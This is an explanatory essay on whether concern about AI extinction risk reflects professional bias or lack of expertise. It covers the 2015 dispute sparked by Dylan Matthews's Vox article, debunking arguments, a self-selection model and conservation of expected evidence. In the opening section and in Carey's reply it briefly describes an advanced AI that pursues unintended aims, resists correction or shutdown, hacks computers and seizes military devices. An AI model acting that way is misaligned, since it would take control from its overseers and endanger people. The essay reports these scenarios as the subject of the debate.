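# Are people who worry about AI risk biased by their profession, or unqualified to judge?

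## The 2015 dispute and the four groups whose opinions get dismissed

AI risk here means the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of human control. The usual worry is that researchers may one day build systems that plan, persuade and do science better than any person. If such a system pursued aims its makers had not intended, people might no longer be able to correct it or switch it off. This section uses "concerned" for people who think this possibility is large enough to deserve priority now, and "sceptical" for those who think it is not.

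Nobody has seen a transition of this kind before, so both camps rely heavily on judgement, and arguments about AI risk often turn into arguments about who is fit to judge. Critics tell concerned computer scientists that their profession has biased them, and tell concerned philosophers and physicists that they lack the expertise. Sceptics face similar charges. Most of these arguments appear in a 2015 exchange that began with a journalist's report from a conference about charity.

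### The conference and the article

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. In its early years, most of them worked on global poverty. Dylan Matthews, a journalist at the news site Vox, sympathised with the movement and knew its members mainly as people who paid for malaria nets and campaigned against cages for hens. He attended its conference, Effective Altruism Global, at Google's campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August 2015. *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026) recalls that most of his conversations that weekend were about AI risk. Four people discussed an AI takeover on the main panel: Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*; Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI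 risk; the computer scientist Stuart Russell; and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

Attendees justified spending a charity conference's time on AI risk by giving Matthews an argument from expected value, which is the size of a benefit multiplied by the probability of getting it. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (Ball, 2021) reproduces the passage. Suppose that 10^52 people could live in the future if humanity survives. An action that lowers the probability of extinction by only one part in 10^30 then saves 10^22 lives in expectation, more than a trillion times the number of people now alive. No programme against poverty can match that figure, and several attendees told Matthews that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

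Matthews objected that the same reasoning would justify almost anything. By that reasoning, if a wizard says humanity will die out unless you give him $10 for a spell, you should pay, because even a tiny chance that he is right, multiplied by an enormous number of lives, outweighs $10. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's Mugging.

In Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), Matthews credited effective altruists with saving lives and taking the suffering of farm animals seriously. But he described the movement as "very white, very male, and dominated by tech industry workers", and thought its priorities had begun to follow the class position and interests of its members. In a remark about the attendees that people still quote, he wrote, "At the risk of overgeneralizing, the computer science majors have convinced each other" that computer science research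 is the best way to save the world.

Ryan Carey and Robert Wiblin, both from inside the movement, disagreed with Matthews about whether the occupations of people who worry about AI are a reason to discount the worry. Carey replied within weeks, and Wiblin in December. Carey (2015), in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, complained that critics could dismiss worriers from any profession as either biased or unqualified. Wiblin (2015), in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves that the best way to save*, added that a person who accepts both charges can no longer learn from anyone's opinion.

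Carey also responded to the rest of the article. He counted four doubts about AI risk itself, which Matthews had covered in a single paragraph: whether human-level AI is possible, whether intelligence alone would give a machine power over people, whether AI systems might remain tools with no aims of their own, and what it would mean for a machine to be friendly. Carey replied to the doubt about power that intelligence gave humans dominion over animals, and that a superintelligent system could make money by trading, break into computers and take control of military devices. MIRI had rejected the style of argument in the wizard example years earlier, and Carey thought the chance of doing useful work on AI safety was large enough that nobody needed to appeal to minuscule probabilities. However, another attendee commented under Carey's post that people at the conference did argue this way, as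 Matthews had said.

People also disagreed about how far AI had taken over the movement. Scott Alexander, who had not attended, reported on his blog Slate Star Codex that, according to the programme, about one event in thirty was explicitly about AI, with two more on extinction risks in general. He also cited a survey of 813 effective altruists, of whom 77 had given money to MIRI and 211 to the Against Malaria Foundation. He thought even the survey overstated interest in AI, because websites about AI risk had done the most to publicise it. He estimated that the whole field of AI risk had less than $5 million a year to spend, compared with roughly $50 billion donated each year to fight global poverty. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), published the same month, put the annual budgets of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million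 each, and noted a separate $10 million gift from Musk for research grants.

These figures show that AI was a minority concern among effective altruists in 2015. They do not refute Matthews, who had written that the movement was "becoming more and more" about AI. Alexander acknowledged that he could not plot a trend from only one year of survey data.

### The threat of tubers

A sharper version of the charge came in early 2017, when Rob Bensinger, a MIRI employee, published anonymous answers to a question he had asked on social media about what people would change in effective altruism. One respondent found it convenient that a movement popular in Silicon Valley had identified computers as one of humanity's biggest problems and decided that people could help by taking comfortable jobs there and donating part of their pay. The respondent suspected that if the fashionable jobs had been in potato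 farming, some effective altruists would be "imploring me to deal with the growing threat of tubers".

The respondent did grant that the arguments for taking AI risk seriously were not transparently wrong. The wording should be treated with some caution, because Bensinger warned in *Anonymous EA comments* that he had paraphrased many of the responses and could not verify who most of the respondents were. Still, the joke makes explicit a claim that Matthews's sentence leaves vague, that these people would have found a different apocalypse if they had worked in a different trade. If that is true, their belief depends on their trade and hardly at all on whether the danger exists.

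A belief can become common in a profession in two ways. The first is professional deformation, in which the habits and interests of an occupation distort the judgement of the people in it. The term translates the French *déformation professionnelle*, which nineteenth-century doctors used for bodily deformities caused by a person's work. The second is self-selection, in which people join a group because of what they already believe, so the group's opinion differs from that of everyone who considered the question.

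In the potato example, professional deformation would mean that an ordinary person starts working with potatoes, spends twenty years thinking about blight and yields, and becomes convinced that the fate of the world depends on the potato. Self-selection would mean that people who were already alarmed about potatoes took up potato research, while those who looked into the matter and felt no alarm did something else. In either case, a poll of potato researchers would find a great deal of alarm. One could tell the two apart by asking people what they believed before they entered the field and again some years later. Under professional deformation their answers would change, while under self-selection the alarm would be there from the start.

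Matthews's phrase about people who "convinced each other" suggests the first process, in which colleagues talk one another into a view. But he was observing a conference, and people attend conferences on subjects they already care about, so some of what he saw was probably self-selection. The anonymous comment fits either process.

Neither process is unique to computing. A commenter on Wiblin's post remarked that researchers in any field tend to believe their field is very important, and that they all sound much alike to outsiders. The commenter concluded that when experts say the fate of the world lies in their field, this is only weak evidence that they are right and no sign that they are wrong. Another commenter, on Carey's post, pointed out that Matthews's charge could equally be made against campaigners against poverty or for animal rights, many of whom also started out in the cause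 they now recommend. Some critics don't mention occupation at all. In *The Great AI Swindle*, Dylan Evans (2015), founder of the company Projection Point, blamed intelligence, calling worry about unfriendly AI "the smart person's Kool Aid", a folly to which only very clever people are prone.

### Four dismissals

Matthews criticized computer scientists who worry about AI risk, but other groups' opinions get dismissed too. An insider builds AI systems or publishes research on them, while an outsider judges AI risk from another field, such as philosophy, economics or physics. On the panel at Google, Russell was an insider and Bostrom an outsider, and both were concerned. Insiders and outsiders can each be concerned or unconcerned, which makes four groups, and critics have a usual reason for dismissing each group's opinion.

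| | Concerned about AI risk | Sceptical of AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Insider** | Overrates their own technology | Is paid not to worry |
| **Outsider** | Does not understand the technology | Has not studied the arguments |

Insiders level the top-left charge at one another. Dario Amodei, a former AI researcher, runs Anthropic, a company that builds AI systems and whose leaders warn about their dangers. In 2025 a user of the social network Threads asked Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, what he thought of Amodei. LeCun called him a "doomer" who keeps building the thing he fears. He said Amodei was either dishonest or morally corrupt, or else had a superiority complex and was, as The Decoder reported, "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems". Like Matthews, who had accused a crowd of a shared blind spot, LeCun treated closeness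 to the technology as a reason for distrust.

Outsiders who worry about AI risk are dismissed for not working in the field. In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was the biggest risk facing civilisation and that governments should regulate it early. Two days later, according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that people who issue such warnings "share a common thread: they don't work in artificial intelligence themselves". Brooks added that people who do work in it know how hard it is to get anything to work at the level of a product. But he had opened by suggesting that regulators look at the self-driving system in Musk's own cars, which gave Musk a connection to AI. This objection to outsiders was already familiar. In Slate Star Codex's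 *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, from 2015, Alexander recalled that around 2007 people had told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in the danger. When Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking, Musk and a number of Oxford philosophers later said that they did, people replied that no real experts in the field agreed.

People often say in conversation that sceptical insiders are paid not to worry, but they seldom put the charge in writing against a named person. A reader commenting on Wiblin's post made a milder version of it, naming nobody, by observing that publicising concern about AI risk "works against the interests of many in the tech community". LeCun would be open to the charge, since he was drawing a salary from Meta, which was investing heavily in AI, when he dismissed fear of an AI takeover as "preposterously ridiculous", a remark that ABC News quoted. Yet he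 has argued that money pushes the other way. In May 2026, after leaving Meta, he urged people to ignore chief executives who predict that AI will destroy jobs, since they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell", according to Fortune. He was talking about employment, not extinction, but the same reasoning applies to both. Alarm can hurt an AI company by inviting regulation, but it can also help by making the company's product sound powerful. Until someone measures the two effects, knowing that a person has a stake in an AI company is not enough to tell which way it has biased their judgement.

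Matthews is an example of the last cell, the outsider who disagrees. The reader who raised the interests of the tech community also wrote that, in fairness to the people he was criticising, Matthews should take the time to read *Superintelligence*. About two weeks later someone else posted a link showing that Matthews had read the book, and had published an article and an interview with Bostrom about it in August 2014, a year before the conference. In this case, the assumption that an outsider who disagrees cannot have done the reading was false. Carey's complaint was narrower and better supported. He said that Matthews had missed MIRI's own rejection of Pascal's Mugging, and could have raised his objections with the people concerned while they were in the same building.

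A person's place in the table depends on the question, and it can change over time. Amodei is an insider on the dangers of AI systems, and LeCun accuses him of exaggerating them. LeCun treats him as an outsider on unemployment. Business Today's *Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing* (2026) quotes LeCun as saying that Amodei "knows absolutely nothing" about how technological revolutions affect the labour market. Matthews has changed columns. In April 2026 he wrote that he had been plainly wrong in 2015 to dismiss the possibility that AI would become hugely important. He added that his mistake wasn't that he failed to adopt the exact views of AI's dangers held by people at the conference, since they disagreed among themselves. He has also left journalism for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI safety. A critic who once told him to read the book could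 now dismiss his opinion because he isn't a computer scientist or because his salary depends on worry about AI.

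## How self-selection and professional habit could distort a group's opinion

All four dismissals in the table explain how a person came to hold an opinion without addressing their reasons for it. Whether that is fair depends on what the critic knows about how the opinion formed and on who is relying on the opinion.

### When the origin of a belief counts against it

Logic teachers warn students against the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin. Their standard example is the chemist August Kekulé, who came to believe that the benzene molecule is a ring after dreaming of a snake eating its own tail. He later confirmed the idea by experiment, and once he had presented the experiments, it would have been silly to object that the idea came from a dream. *The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes someone who concludes that the Wright brothers must be liars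 because flight is a religious idea. It advises giving technical arguments, where they exist, priority over psychoanalysing the people involved.

But a belief's origins do sometimes matter. McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, denies that judging a belief by its origins is a fallacy in general. If you draw a marble from an urn without looking at it, and then learn that 90% of the urn's marbles are white, you have good reason to think yours is white. Similarly, if you learn that a belief came from a source that is right nine times out of ten, you have some reason to think the belief is true, and if the source is usually wrong, you have some reason to think it is false.

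A debunking argument is an argument that a belief deserves less trust because of how someone acquired it. To assess one, it helps to ask whether the origin of the belief is also the person's evidence for it. The philosopher White (2010) explains in *You just believe that because* that the word "because" can refer to either a belief's cause or its justification. He believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, and this memory both causes and justifies his belief. In Kekulé's case, a dream caused his belief about the structure of benzene, but experiments justified it.

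McBrayer illustrates what can go wrong when the cause of a belief is also the evidence for it. You believe that your car's petrol tank is full because the gauge reads full. If a friend finds that someone has cut the wire between the tank and the gauge, you lose your reason to think the tank is full but gain no reason to think it is empty. If he finds instead that the factory fitted the float wrongly, so that the gauge reads full when the tank is empty, you should believe that the tank is empty.

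Most charges of professional bias, even when they succeed, show only that an opinion is uninformative. If a computer scientist would be alarmed about AI whether or not it was dangerous, her alarm is not evidence of danger, but it is not evidence of safety either. To treat it as evidence of safety, a critic would have to show that computer scientists worry more when there is less to worry about, which is a much stranger claim.

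The charge that self-selection or professional habit distorts computer scientists' views on AI risk matters most to people who rely on those views because they haven't studied AI themselves. If the views don't track the actual risk, these people lose their reason for relying on them. That is a reason not to trust a poll of programmers, but it isn't much of a reason to give up a computer scientist's argument if you have read it and checked the steps. In practice almost nobody checks every step, and most people's views on AI risk rest partly on trust, so the charge has some force for nearly everyone.

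The computer scientist might herself wonder whether her profession has misled her. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who had a similar worry. In 1961 Cohen chose to study at Oxford over Harvard, more or less because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements true by virtue of meaning from statements true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

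Vavova defines an irrelevant influence as something that has influenced a person's belief but doesn't bear on whether the belief is true. Every belief has some influence of this kind, so not all such influences can be disqualifying. To find out which ones are, she imagines an experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients, and leave convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that half the participants saw a video with subliminal cues that made them misread the data, but they can't say which half you were in. You can't reason that pet therapy works and you believe it does, so you must have been in the half that saw no cues, because that assumes what is in doubt. There is an even chance that you misread the data, so you should become less confident.

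Vavova's principle is that you must revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rest on the belief or on the arguments for it. She rejects a stricter rule on which you must revise a belief unless you have independent reason to think you are *not* mistaken. Nobody could satisfy that rule for all their beliefs at once, so it leads to doubting everything. In the case of AI risk, her principle requires a critic to show that someone's profession probably biased them, not only that it could have.

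On her account, Cohen does have reason to worry. He thought the two universities were equally good, yet students' opinions varied with which one they attended, so at least one university was probably leading its students into error. He had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. If he had known that Harvard's leading philosopher was very charismatic and Oxford's was dull, he could have suspected that charisma had swayed the Harvard students, and kept his own belief.

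White thinks that worries like Cohen's come down to disagreement, and that Cohen should be troubled because intelligent people with the same arguments reject his view. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everybody into the same opinion, nobody would disagree, but everybody would still have reason to doubt it. If she is right, agreement within a profession doesn't show that the profession is unbiased.

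Cohen chose Oxford on something like a whim, which matters to his case. If students had gone to Oxford because they already accepted the distinction, opinions would have differed between the universities just as much, without either university having influenced anyone. People seldom become AI safety researchers, whose job is to study or reduce harm from AI, on a whim, so a critic who tells one of them "you only believe that because of your job" may have the order of events backwards. But even if the belief came first, a poll of such researchers can be very misleading.

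### A numerical model of self-selection

Suppose many people read the same arguments about AI risk and each estimates the probability of catastrophe. Their median estimate is 3%. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*, are a convenient way to describe how much they differ. On this scale, the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as large as the step from 1% to 9%. Suppose the readers' log-odds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, so about two thirds of their estimates fall between 0.7% and 12%. Finally, suppose the most worried 5% take jobs in AI safety, and nobody changes their mind afterwards. These numbers are only an illustration, but they make it possible to work out what a poll would find.

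1. A probability of 3% has log-odds of ln(0.03/0.97) = −3.476. This is the middle of the distribution.
2. The top 5% of a normal distribution starts 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. Here that is −3.476 + 1.645 × 1.5 = −1.009, or a probability of 27%. Everyone who joins the field believes at least this much.
3. The mean of the top 5% lies 2.063 standard deviations above the middle, which is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off (0.1031) divided by 0.05. That gives −3.476 + 2.063 × 1.5 = −0.382, or 41%.
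4. The mean of the other 95% lies 0.1031/0.95 = 0.109 standard deviations below the middle. That gives −3.476 − 0.109 × 1.5 = −3.640, or about 2.6%.

So the typical member of the field believes 41%, while the people left behind average 2.6%. (These averages are on the log-odds scale. Averaging the probabilities directly still gives 41% for the members, but about 5% for everyone else, because a few fairly worried people pull the figure up.)

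Nobody in this example reasoned badly, gave in to colleagues or protected a salary. A visitor to the field would meet sincere people who had read the arguments and all thought the danger was serious. Polling more of them wouldn't correct for the self-selection, since a thousand members would give the same 41% as ten. Polling everyone outside the field would show almost no sign that the worried people had left.

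The size of the effect depends on the assumptions. If the most worried 20% join instead of 5%, the typical member puts the risk at about 20%. The result is the same if 5% join but the standard deviation is 1 instead of 1.5. Selection therefore distorts a field's opinion most when the field is small and people disagree widely on the question, and AI safety was very small in 2015.

The same arithmetic applies to the people who build AI systems. If the least worried 5% of readers went to build them, the typical builder would put the risk at about 0.14%, or one in 700. Most people probably go into AI research for reasons that have little to do with extinction, so the real effect on builders should be weaker. But anyone who discounts the worriers' opinions because of selection should be prepared to discount the builders' opinions somewhat too.

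An outsider who knows all this could correct for the selection by subtracting 3.094 from the members' log-odds, which returns the estimate to 3%. This is right if the spread among readers is noise, caused by differences in temperament, mood or how much science fiction they had read, so that the members are just the readers who happened to arrive at high estimates.

The correction is wrong if the spread reflects differences in understanding. The arguments may be difficult, and the people who follow them best may end up the most worried. In that case, the members joined because they saw something other readers missed, and an outsider who corrects back to 3% discards that information. The people who understand most may instead be the least worried, in which case the best estimate is below 3% and the correction is too small.

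The gap between the members' opinion and the median reader's could easily come partly from the members' better understanding and partly from self-selection and professional habit. An outsider should disregard only the second part.

| Share of the gap due to understanding | Outsider's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| One quarter | 6% |
| One half | 13% |
| Three quarters | 24% |
| All | 41% |

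Even if three quarters of the gap is noise, the outsider's estimate doubles. Two people can therefore agree that AI safety researchers are a self-selected group and still disagree a lot about how much to discount their views. To settle the disagreement, they would need to measure how well people understand the arguments, separately from whether they accept them.

### Philosophers of religion

Philosophers of religion are a real group that resembles the one in the model, and philosophers have been arguing about them for years. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of philosophers' opinions, 16% of 1,803 respondents accepted or leaned towards theism and 70% accepted or leaned towards atheism. Among the 101 respondents who specialised in philosophy of religion, 69% accepted or leaned towards theism and 20% towards atheism. Excluding these specialists lowers the overall share for theism to 13%.

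The philosopher Helen De Cruz found a similar asymmetry in 2011 and 2012, when she surveyed 802 people, most of them graduate students or PhD-holders in philosophy, about arguments for and against the existence of God. The blog post *Interesting Discussion of the Results of Helen de Cruz's Recent Survey* (exapologist, 2012) summarises the debate that followed. Philosophers asked whether specialists who were not theists should become less confident, and whether non-specialists should defer to the theist majority among specialists. The main reply was that self-selection, motivated reasoning and confirmation bias could explain the majority. People make the same arguments about AI risk. Someone who defers to AI safety researchers about extinction but not to philosophers of religion about God, or the reverse, should be able to explain how the cases differ.

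*Does It Matter What Philosophers Think*, a newsletter essay, argues that even though most philosophers are atheists, it doesn't follow that the experts favor atheism, because the relevant experts, philosophers of religion, are mostly theists. It grants some merit to the objection that theists are more likely to choose that field, but points to philosophers who became theists through studying the arguments, including Antony Flew and Edward Feser. These converts show that study can change minds, but to learn which way it usually changes them, one needs to know what specialists believed before they entered the field.

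*Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz 2018) reports an anonymous survey in which De Cruz asked academic philosophers of religion why they had chosen the field, what they believed, and whether their beliefs had changed since they became philosophers. She concluded that factors such as upbringing definitely influence their philosophical views and, more tentatively, that this should worry them. She expected the answers to understate the influence, since people can't identify everything that affects them and philosophers like to think that arguments guide them.

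The blog Skeptic Ink quotes a writer named Mannino, who analyzed her data and considered whether the theist majority among philosophers of religion reflects expert knowledge or selection. According to the passage, the ratio of theists to atheists and agnostics declines with exposure to philosophy of religion. If that is right, the field has many theists because theists enter it, while studying the arguments moves people somewhat away from theism. Anyone who looked only at the specialists' final opinions would wrongly conclude that expertise makes people more theist. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from volunteers' own accounts of how their beliefs changed.

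De Cruz also cites studies in which theist philosophers rated arguments for God's existence more favourably, and atheist philosophers rated arguments against it more favourably. A person's prior belief can thus affect both which field they enter and how they judge its arguments.

One difference between the cases favours AI safety researchers. Many people acquire their religious beliefs in childhood, before they have met any philosophical argument, so a field that attracts believers attracts people for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the arguments. Few people grow up believing that AI will destroy humanity. If people join AI safety because the arguments persuaded them, the field at least selects them by their response to arguments. That response may reflect some understanding, but it may also reflect a weakness for arguments of that type, so self-selection could still bias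 the field's opinion, as it could in the religious case.

### Selection among arguments

Self-selection also affects which arguments get made. The forecaster Nuño Sempere claims that people put more effort into finding arguments for AI risk than against it. This may be because a person who thinks that AI could end the world has good reason to spend years working out how, while a person who finds the idea far-fetched will usually work on something else. A newcomer then finds many polished arguments for the risk and a few hasty ones against it. She could end up too worried even if every author was honest and she weighed everything she read fairly.

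In the introduction to their interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) state that very few sceptical experts had written out, point by point, where they thought the argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* went wrong. As a result, Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had probably scrutinised the classic arguments as carefully as almost anyone in the world. He wanted the field to grow, but he thought that the more developed arguments had serious gaps and that the newer ones, which he found more plausible, often consisted of a couple of recent blog posts.

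Garfinkel objected that we learn little by counting possible AI designs unless we also consider how one gets chosen. He was responding to an argument some people make, that most of the goals an advanced AI could have would lead it to do harmful things such as seizing resources, so the AI systems people build will probably do them. He pointed out that most combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane leave at least one open, yet nobody should predict that engineers will build aeroplanes that fly with open windows. This objection takes no special knowledge of computing, so if few people had pressed it by 2020, lack of effort seems a better explanation than lack of ability.

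That was six years ago, and AI risk has since attracted far more attention from all sides, so the imbalance may have shrunk. Even where it persists, a good reply to Sempere is that counting arguments proves nothing without a model of who makes them. Suppose that a year of searching turns up two respectable arguments for the right side of a question, or one for the wrong side. Worried people have searched for twenty years in total, and sceptics for two. If the risk is real, we should expect 40 arguments for it and 2 against. If it isn't, we should expect 20 for and 4 against. Arguments for AI risk far outnumber those against it in both cases. A reader who finds 30 for and 3 against is halfway between the two predictions and has learned very little.

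This reply weakens the position of anyone impressed by the number of arguments for AI risk, but it also limits what a sceptic can conclude from Sempere's claim. Knowing that the effort was unequal doesn't tell you how much to discount the arguments, and the inequality may itself be related to whether the risk is real. Sceptics may have written little because they never looked, or because they looked for an afternoon and found nothing they wanted to publish. Using their silence as evidence requires a likelihood ratio (how much more probable the silence is if AI risk is real than if it isn't), and nobody has a good estimate of it.

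The filter can even hide arguments for AI risk. Someone who thinks they have found an easy way to build a very dangerous system has a strong reason to keep quiet about it, so the published case may leave out some of the most worrying considerations. Repetition can also mislead, since ten people who got an argument from the same essay can look like ten independent sources. Readers can partly correct for these problems by searching for the best objection to each argument, but they can't weigh an objection that nobody has bothered to think of.

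### What programming and philosophy might do to judgement

Anyone who claims that a profession distorts its members' judgement needs to explain how. The programmer and essayist Maciej Ceglowski suggested an explanation for his own profession in a talk that The New Atlantis quotes at length. He said that programmers spend their formative years working on deterministic systems that other people designed. These can be very complicated, but a programmer who finds the right abstraction can always make sense of them. After enough successes, people who are good at this become convinced that they can understand any system from first principles, without training in it. Ceglowski thinks this confidence is dangerous because the real world is hard to capture in abstractions and reacts to attempts to change it.

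Ceglowski was attacking the idea that software can fix society, so applying his account to AI risk takes a further step. A programmer who believes that enough cleverness can solve any problem might also believe that a clever enough machine could take over the world. He might underrate how slow experiments are, how often plans fail, and how hard other people would fight back. However, the same habit could make him complacent. If he thinks any system can be mastered with the right abstraction, he may see keeping an AI under control as just another engineering problem that good engineers will solve. So even if programming does make people overconfident, it isn't clear whether they will be overconfident about the danger or the remedy. Russell and LeCun, both computer scientists, came to opposite conclusions.

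Ceglowski's description also fits modern AI research rather poorly. Machine learning researchers train their systems on data instead of writing out the rules, and often can't explain afterwards how the systems work. That ought to discourage the belief that every system is tractable. If this work distorts judgement, it may be by teaching people to trust experiments and distrust long chains of abstract reasoning. That habit is usually sensible, but it would mislead them about a danger that nobody can observe until it is too late.

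Philosophers may have the opposite habit. Their training rewards them for following an argument from plausible premises to its conclusion, even if the conclusion is shocking. Some of the attendees Matthews met in 2015 reasoned this way when they argued from expected value that AI risk mattered far more than global poverty. This habit is risky because small doubts accumulate. If an argument has ten independent steps and each is 90% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is only 35%, even though no single step looks weak. Vague terms also make a doubtful step easy to miss, and Garfinkel complained that the classic arguments rely on fuzzy concepts such as "optimisation power" and on toy thought experiments.

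But philosophers also learn that if an argument's conclusion is absurd, at least one of its premises must be false. Matthews used the wizard who demands $10 to argue this way. So when an argument concludes that AI may kill everyone, it isn't obvious whether a philosopher will accept the conclusion or reject a premise.

There is better evidence that philosophical training fails to protect people from ordinary influences. De Cruz describes experiments by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who gave philosophers and other people scenarios in which one person's death saves five. In some, saving the five meant pushing a man off a footbridge, and in others it meant flipping a switch to divert a trolley. Participants were then asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. Philosophers were less likely to endorse the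 doctrine if they had seen the pushing scenario first, even when they were encouraged to reflect and although they almost certainly knew the doctrine already. This is a reason for some humility about expert judgement in general, but it doesn't show that philosophers are especially drawn to extreme conclusions.

By Vavova's standard, both accounts of professional deformation show that error is possible but not yet that it is probable. Even a comparison of people's estimates before and after they entered the field would be hard to interpret, because AI has changed so much in the meantime. A programmer who was calm in 2015 and is frightened in 2026 may have absorbed her colleagues' fears or noticed what AI can now do. It would be more useful to compare her with people who started out equally calm and watched the same progress from another profession.

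## Whether dismissing both insiders and outsiders leaves a view that nothing could change

Critics usually accuse one group of bias or ignorance, and they may be right about that group. In 2015, Carey complained about the effect of combining two such charges. He wrote that people who try to reduce AI risk "can't win", because critics call them uninformed if they aren't computer scientists and accuse them of promoting themselves if they are.

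Wiblin made the same complaint by asking readers to imagine the reverse of what Matthews had described: the people who know most about computers are calm about AI, while chefs, musicians and magazine copy editors are worried. Nobody could accuse the chefs of promoting their own profession, yet Wiblin expected almost everyone to find them less persuasive than worried computer scientists. Someone who dismisses the computer scientists for being experts and the chefs for not being experts has made their own view "unresponsive to anyone else's judgement".

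### The argument in steps

Neither man set the argument out formally, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who is concerned about AI risk is either an insider or an outsider.
2. An insider's concern is no evidence of danger, because the profession produces it.
3. An outsider's concern is no evidence of danger, because outsiders don't understand the technology.
4. So nobody's concern is evidence of danger.
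5. If concern is no evidence of danger, lack of concern is no evidence of safety.
6. So nobody's opinion, whichever way it points, should change anyone's estimate of the risk.
7. But some people's opinions should change our estimates, at least on questions we haven't fully examined ourselves.
8. So either insiders' concern or outsiders' concern is some evidence of danger after all.

In support of the seventh step, Wiblin pointed out that the first people to notice a danger in a new technology nearly always work on it or close to it. He guessed that physicists were the first to worry about nuclear weapons. Dismissing experts' alarm as self-interested would therefore mean dismissing most early warnings, including the correct ones.

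The argument works only against someone who makes both charges. Matthews accused insiders of bias and Brooks accused outsiders of ignorance, and neither contradicted himself. Worried people hear both charges, so they may mistake several ordinary opponents for one very unreasonable one.

Sometimes the same person does make both objections. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, retells an old case in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, wrote in 1631 that the courts took an accused woman's evil life as proof of guilt, but also took a good life as proof, because witches try to appear virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as further proof. People who followed a single trial heard only one of the two opposing arguments, but Spee had seen enough cases to notice that no behaviour could have helped the accused.

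In a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen suggested that worried people who build AI are claiming credit for the importance of their own work. He said that AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers", and that AI risk has become an apocalyptic cult that has drawn in fringe characters, wealthy donors and some industry experts. Together, these charges seem to cover almost everyone who worries about AI risk. But Andreessen added that attacking people's motives isn't enough, and he gave a separate argument against the danger.

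Matthews may not have been making even the first charge in full. A reader of Wiblin's post suggested a more charitable interpretation, on which the suspicion is only about computer scientists' remedy. They think the answer to AI risk is more computer science research, when it might be political lobbying or a change in society's approach to AI. Carey's dilemma doesn't apply to a critic who says this, because that critic can accept insiders' judgment that the danger is real and still doubt their solution.

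### What a worried or a calm researcher can show

The fifth step, from concern to lack of concern, is the least obvious. It is a fact about probability, which an example makes clearer. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that AI risk is serious, and you are about to ask a researcher whether she is concerned. You think there is a 60% chance she will be concerned if the risk is serious and a 30% chance if it isn't, so her opinion is informative but far from reliable.

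Imagine 1,000 such situations. The risk is serious in 50 of them, and she is concerned in 30 of those. It isn't serious in the other 950, and she is concerned in 285 of those. So she is concerned in 315 situations, and the risk is serious in 30 of them, or about 9.5%. She is unconcerned in the other 685, and the risk is serious in 20 of them, or about 2.9%.

Her concern would therefore raise your belief from 5% to 9.5%, and her lack of concern would lower it to 2.9%. The rise is bigger than the fall, but it is also less likely to happen. If you weight each result by its probability, you get 0.315 × 9.5% + 0.685 × 2.9%, which is 5% again. This always happens. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and a possible observation E,

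P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E).

Yudkowsky calls this rule conservation of expected evidence. It is a standard result, and the statistics blog post *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* credits it to a 1983 paper by Goldstein. If one answer would raise your belief, the other must lower it. Otherwise you could predict before asking which way your belief would move, and you should have changed it already.

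A critic might say that the researcher's concern would show nothing, because computer scientists worry about AI whether or not it is dangerous. He is claiming that she is equally likely to be concerned whether or not the risk is serious, say with probability 0.3. If he is right, she is unconcerned with probability 0.7 in both cases, so her lack of concern would show nothing either. Your belief should then stay at 5% whatever she tells you.

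Wiblin recalled that many people used to cite computer scientists' apparent lack of concern as a good reason not to worry. Sceptics who made this argument, and later dismissed computer scientists who did worry as biased, were counting computer scientists' opinions only when those opinions agreed with their own.

### Ignoring people without ignoring arguments

A sceptic can avoid the charge of holding a view that nothing could change by consistently ignoring the opinions of worried and calm people alike, and by denying that other people's opinions should have changed his mind in the first place.

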